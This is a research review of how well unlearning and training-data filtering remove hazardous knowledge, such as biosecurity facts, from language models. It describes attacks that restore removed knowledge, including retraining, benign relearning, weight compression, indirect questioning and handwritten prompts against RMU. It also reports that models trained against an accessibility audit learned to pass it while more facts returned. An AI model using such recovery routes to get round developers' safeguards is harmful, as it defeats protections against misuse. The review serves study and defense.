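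Harmless data can also restore removed facts in language models. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed the names of some invented authors from Llama 2 7B. They then trained the model either on other facts about the same authors or on questions about different authors' names. The questions restored far more of the removed facts, with which they shared a sentence form but no subject. In one setting, the facts about the same authors restored nothing even after long training. Rephrasing the unwanted facts in many ways before removing them made this kind of recovery much weaker.

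Auditors should therefore also include harmless data in a relearning test. Someone who downloads an edited model and adapts it for an innocent purpose could unintentionally restore part of what the developer removed.

### Predicting recovery without retraining

Relearning tests take a lot of computation because the auditor has to repeat the training with many settings. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score, J-Access, intended to predict recovery of the removed knowledge using only the edited model. The test uses questions that point to a removed fact without stating it. For each question, the auditor takes the model's internal states at middle and late layers and estimates which words those states would lead to if nothing blocked them. The fact counts as accessible if one of its words is among the ten most likely, although the model doesn't write it.

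Song and colleagues compare the share A of accessible facts in the edited model with two reference models, the original and one that never saw the facts:

J-Access = (A_edited − A_never) / (A_original − A_never)

If the shares are 45% for the edited model, 60% for the original and 10% for a model that never saw the facts, the score is (45 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.7. A score of 0 means the removed facts are no more accessible in the edited model than in the one that never saw them.

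Researchers scored 398 publicly available models. Other researchers had used eight methods to remove facts about invented authors from these models. In 85% of them, the facts were more accessible than in a model that never saw them, and the median score was 0.69. The researchers who did the scoring then retrained some of the models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others. They gave the same training to the model that never saw the facts and subtracted its gains from those of the other models.

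Models with higher scores tended to need fewer training steps to recover (rank correlation −0.70). Scores were more weakly correlated with the number of facts that returned, at +0.35. That correlation was only +0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, which are the models an auditor would most want to rank.

Within a model, the score predicted which facts would return barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.504. The best alternative reached only 0.582. Song and colleagues suggest that removal blocks a route that many facts share, and that retraining reopens it for all of them. Whatever the reason, a developer can't use the score to certify that the most dangerous facts in particular are gone.

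The audit also stops working when developers train against it. Song and colleagues modified a removal method to penalize accessibility. As they raised the penalty, the audit score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The penalty had trained the model to pass the audit, so an auditor should keep at least one test out of the training process.

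Removal sometimes lasted. With one setting of training in reverse, only 2.5% of the facts returned, compared with 80% for another setting of the same method, and the model with the more thorough removal also did better at other tasks. But the models had learned these facts in a short round of later training, and Deeb and Roger also found that facts learned this way were easier to remove. The result isn't evidence that the same settings would remove knowledge of biology or computer security that a model absorbed from millions of documents.

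### What slower recovery is worth

People who build these methods can reply that removal can be useful without being permanent. Of the six attackers, only the holder of the weights can retrain a model freely. Li and colleagues designed their method for companies that keep the weights and let customers send prompts. A user who gets past such a model's refusals can extract much less hazardous knowledge. If the company also lets customers train their own versions, it can repeat the removal before deploying each one. It can also keep an unedited model for approved users, such as virologists and security researchers, who would otherwise lose knowledge they need.

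Deeb and Roger accept part of this argument. They write that complete removal is a stricter standard than necessary, and that safety may require only that information is hard enough to reach. But they worry that nobody knows how to measure "hard enough" reliably. Li and colleagues ran a small check with one biosecurity and one cybersecurity question. An automated search for prompts succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps but failed against the edited model after 2,500. Later researchers still got removed information out of RMU models with prompts written by hand. Removal is therefore one useful layer of protection against users who don't have the weights, but the company still has to monitor what they ask.

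Slower recovery gives much less protection against someone who has the weights. LOCUS at least quadrupled the number of training steps needed to return to a given score, but that number was so small to begin with that it is still small. Needing suitable data isn't much of a barrier either, since 100 questions were enough in that experiment and harmless text can sometimes help.

Some newer methods aim to prevent relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests one on Zephyr. After an ordinary removal method, three passes of relearning raised biosecurity accuracy from 26% to 51%, while the immunized version resisted the same training. That result covers only the training tried in the experiment. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier method of this kind, and when they searched more widely over training settings, the model matched the original given the same training. A developer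 who publishes the weights of such a model can therefore report how much effort failed to restore the knowledge, but can't claim that more effort would also fail.

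## Checking whether removed knowledge can be inferred from what the model still knows

Relearning tests check whether a removal method left facts in the weights. But a model that has completely lost a fact may still be able to infer it from other facts. Suppose a developer removes the founding year of the World Health Organization. If the model still knows that the organization celebrated its 70th anniversary in 2018, subtraction gives 1948. Searching the model for the deleted fact would turn up nothing, just as searching the census tables turns up no individual records.

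Distances can reveal a city in the same way. Take a flat map with units of 100 kilometres and three known cities at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 10). A model has lost the position of a fourth city, but knows that it is 5 units from the first city, 5 from the second and 6 from the third. The first two distances give

x² + y² = 25
(x − 6)² + y² = 25

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 12x − 36 = 0, so x is 3 and y is either 4 or −4. The third city is 6 units from (3, 4) but 14 from (3, −4), so the missing city is at (3, 4), and we can look up its name in any atlas. If the model retains more distances than the calculation needs, the calculation can tolerate small errors in them, as Dinur and Nissim's attacks do with inexact totals.

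Deleting one of these distances helps only if the model has few others. If it has the distances to a hundred cities, almost any three are enough to locate the city. Someone erasing the location would have to delete 98 of them, and the remaining two would still narrow it down to two points. One of those points might be in the sea, which would leave only the other.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a stricter standard for removal. Let K be the set of facts the model knew, U the facts that the method removed, and R a set of rules of inference. *Deep unlearning* of a fact k requires that

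k does not follow from K \ U under the rules R

where K \ U is everything in K that is not in U. Ideally U is as small as possible, but every chain of reasoning that leads to k has to lose at least one link. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a fact backward to find which of its supporting facts to sever.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports a case in which removal greatly reduced a model's confidence that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. The model's confidence was still fairly high for two related claims, that Bridgewater borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County. Neighbouring towns can be in different counties, so these claims don't strictly imply the removed fact, and a definition based on strict rules could miss the inference, even though a good guess may be enough for an attacker.

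### Can a model combine facts from different documents?

A person can solve the distance problem by hand. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a language model does something similar on its own when the distances are scattered through its training data. The test was motivated by a scenario in which a developer deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leaves hints in other documents.

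The experimenters gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) meaningless names such as "City 50337". They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's approximate distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. One statement put City 50337 at 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. No statement gave the city's real name or mentioned its country. The model then had to answer questions about the city without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning.

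The other four tasks had the same structure. The table gives results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions | The real city | Named it correctly 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | Each coin's bias | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models leaned the right way between biases of 0.7 and 0.8 |
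| Functions | Single inputs and outputs | The formula | Often right for simple formulas, poor for more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several secret bits is odd or even | Each bit | Gave the right values an average probability of 80% |

The parity task uses the exclusive-or again, so the model could only have learned the bits by combining examples. The coin task also needs many examples, since telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

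The model's inferences were patchy. It could name the city more than half the time, but it was bad at estimating distances from that city to nearby places. It was also only slightly better than the baseline at composing two functions it had learned. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. The experimenters concluded that this kind of inference was unreliable, and that models of the time were unlikely to manage it with the more complex facts that matter for safety. Their training data also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because it contained thousands of consistent clues to the same secret and nothing irrelevant.

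In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found almost no inference. They invented people with random birth years and trained models on pairs of facts that together imply a third. For example, a model might learn that one person was born in 2000 and another was born in the same year. The table shows how often Llama 2 13B got the implied fact right.

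| Inference | Guessing | Facts learned separately | Facts learned side by side | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two birth years → whether they are the same | 50% | 50.8% | 51.8% | 100% |
| One birth year and "same year as" → the other birth year | 5% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 100% |
| Two "same year as" links → a third link | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 89.3% |

The last column shows that the model could do the reasoning. It failed when it had to recall the facts first. Adding examples of correct reasoning to the training data made no significant difference. Training the model to write down the relevant facts before answering helped it compare two birth years, but didn't help when it had to recall which people were born in the same year.

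The two papers tested different things. In the city experiment, thousands of statements pointed to something the model already knew well, while Hu and colleagues used a single link between two fictional people. The hints about a hazardous fact in a real corpus could resemble either case, so a developer can't tell from either result what to expect.

Results from 2025 are also mixed. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which always answers in German. They then showed it sample conversations in which the assistant behaved like one of the three, and asked for that chatbot's name. GPT-4o could often name the German-speaking chatbot but usually not the other two, and the smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises other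 work in which models trained only to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky.

All of these models are old, and most of the tests made them answer immediately. A current model that reasons at length can write down the facts it remembers one by one, then draw the conclusion from its own text. This makes the cases in the table's hard columns more like those in the easy one. An auditor should test the model the developer plans to release and let it reason for as long as a real user could let it.

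### Asking indirectly after a removal

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether indirect questions can reveal knowledge that was removed from a model. One of its facts is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. The direct question asks for his country of citizenship, and an indirect one asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France.

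In deep unlearning, the removed fact is the conclusion of a chain of reasoning, but here it is a step toward another answer. A model that answers "Europe" has apparently still used the fact about France, unless it had separately learned that the man was European.

Chains like this are one of six kinds of indirect question in the benchmark. The others require applying a general rule to a case, recognizing something by another name, finding what two things have in common, eliminating alternatives, or reasoning backward from a false premise. The facts came from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. Qian and colleagues applied six removal methods to three open models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

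How well a removal seemed to work depended heavily on the kind of question. On Llama 3.1 8B, training in reverse cut accuracy by 72% on direct questions but only 33% on elimination questions. PALU, which evens out the probabilities of the model's most likely next words, cut accuracy by 21% on direct questions and 79% on elimination questions. After another method, accuracy on some kinds of indirect question rose. An auditor who used only one kind of question could have ranked these methods in almost any order, depending on the kind chosen.

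Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the answers that the edited models no longer gave, without supplying any new information. They used three attacks: asking five times with some randomness and counting any correct answer as a success, compressing the weights to four bits each, and repeating the question's key words. The table shows the share of answers recovered, averaged here over the three models and three attacks.

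| Removal method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training in reverse | 60% | 65% |
| Negative preference optimization, a more stable variant | 51% | 53% |
| Subtracting a "task vector" from the weights | 34% | 40% |
| PALU | 22% | 32% |
| RMU | 41% | 44% |
| Shifting attention away from key words | 63% | 59% |

Indirect answers came back more often in 40 of the 54 comparisons, but the difference is small, with averages of 49% and 45%. More importantly, close to half of the answers came back either way. On Llama, PALU held the figure to 13% or less, but it halved the model's score on a set of reasoning tests.

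Qian and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because removal mostly blocks the direct route to a fact and leaves its connections to other facts intact. This is plausible, since the training examples for a removal are usually direct questions about the fact. But guessing could also explain part of the difference. Someone who picks at random among six inhabited continents has a 60% chance of being right at least once in five tries, compared with about 2.5% for someone who picks among 200 countries. The recovery rate doesn't correct for this, and it would be hard to find a control model that never knew such public facts.

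### Keeping the material out of training

If removal after training leaves so much behind, a developer can instead filter the training data. Let Y be the unwanted fact, D′ the documents left after filtering and θ the weights of a model trained on them. By the data-processing inequality,

I(θ; Y) ≤ I(D′; Y)

provided that nothing else in the training process depends on Y. The model can't know more about the fact than the remaining documents reveal, which is a guarantee that no method in the previous section offers. But if one of those documents mentions the 70th anniversary in 2018, they reveal the founding year completely, and the inequality rules out nothing. How much of this the model actually learns depends on how good it is at drawing conclusions.

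O'Brien and colleagues ran what is still the largest open test of filtering. They built their blocklist by using a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. They then trained each model on 550 billion tokens. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

They also found that always choosing the longest answer on the WMDP biosecurity test scores 46%, far above chance. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, where models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

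The filtered models resisted further training on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such training run would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle for an attacker, since the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to produce.

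Newer methods make removed knowledge even harder to recover. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares data filtering with RMU, an editing method, for removing medical knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much further training as the RMU-edited model to catch up with an unfiltered model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model in reverse on that text throughout pretraining. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens to catch up as a model trained with filtering alone.

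### Supplying the information in the prompt

None of this helps if a user provides the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well because they could use the information in the prompt, even though they had never learned the subject.

*Circuit breaking*, which scrambles internal states much as RMU does, prevented this. It targets the model's ability to use the information, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who first trained the model further and then supplied the abstract.

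O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right document could read it themselves, so a model that repeats its contents adds little. This argument is weaker for a model that can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds, because the combination may not appear in any of them. They also see an advantage in a filtered model's ability to use documents it is given. A company that keeps its weights private could train one filtered model and give it access to a restricted library only when it is working for trusted users.

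### How much comes back from permitted data

Maiwald and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how well a model can perform without the filtered material. They trained protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and the filtered models improved 36% as much. On other proteins, the two kinds of model improved equally.

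The gap between filtered and unfiltered models therefore widened with size, which *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also found for language models. The filtered models improved with size too, even though the wider gap makes filtering look more effective for larger models. A filtered model that reaches a dangerous level of ability is still dangerous, however far it is behind the unfiltered one.

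Further training on laboratory measurements of permitted proteins closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. Training on the withheld sequences themselves fully restored the filtered model's performance for less than $80, even for the largest model, and most of those sequences are public.

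But a filter that removed some families of viruses mainly affected the model's performance on those families. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for proposals to control access to the most sensitive data, because a model couldn't easily make up for missing data on one family by learning about others.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe could still extract some information about a filtered subject from the internal states of Evo 2, a genome model. The paper compared Evo 2 with a general language model, so the result doesn't show how much the filter had removed.

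### Where ordinary science begins

To stop a model from deriving a hazardous fact, a developer may have to remove harmless facts that imply it. *UnUnlearning* (2024) illustrates this with animals. If a tiger is a big, striped cat, a model that has lost the concept of a tiger can rebuild it from "big", "striped" and "cat". Deleting "striped" would prevent that, but the model would no longer understand zebras. Similarly, a developer may want a model to answer school chemistry questions without knowing how to make a bomb, though bomb-making builds on school chemistry. Glukhov and colleagues' limit on information censorship leads to the same conflict between blocking hazardous knowledge and keeping harmless knowledge.

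Experiments have measured the damage from filters that target a subject directly. In the medical experiment, removing single tokens slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on other sciences. Removing whole documents lowered biology scores more for the same reduction in medical ability, because it also discards the harmless parts of each document.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the training data had little effect on general knowledge, but their test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions, and a virologist would notice gaps in the filtered model's knowledge. Their stricter filter, which used only a blocklist, also discarded a lot of harmless text. It removed 9.36% of documents in the last phase of training, compared with 4.96% when a classifier checked each flagged document, so the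 classifier cleared almost half of what the blocklist had flagged.

The boundary was sharper for proteins. Removing 42 times as many entries made a mid-sized model only about 1.6 times worse on viral proteins and barely changed its performance on others. But the measure of harmless ability covered only non-viral proteins, so any loss to vaccine research counts as successful removal.

These filters remove text or sequences about the unwanted subject, but they can leave other material from which someone could derive it. According to the medical study, some documents improve a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of it, and the study's classifier would miss them. None of these studies measured how much ordinary biology a developer would have to delete before a capable model could no longer work out what was removed.

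O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false information about the subject, which might have spoiled its inferences without deleting any science. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the science and putting a special marker before hazardous sentences during training, so that the model learns which knowledge to withhold. This avoids damaging neighbouring subjects, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who downloads the model can try to extract it.
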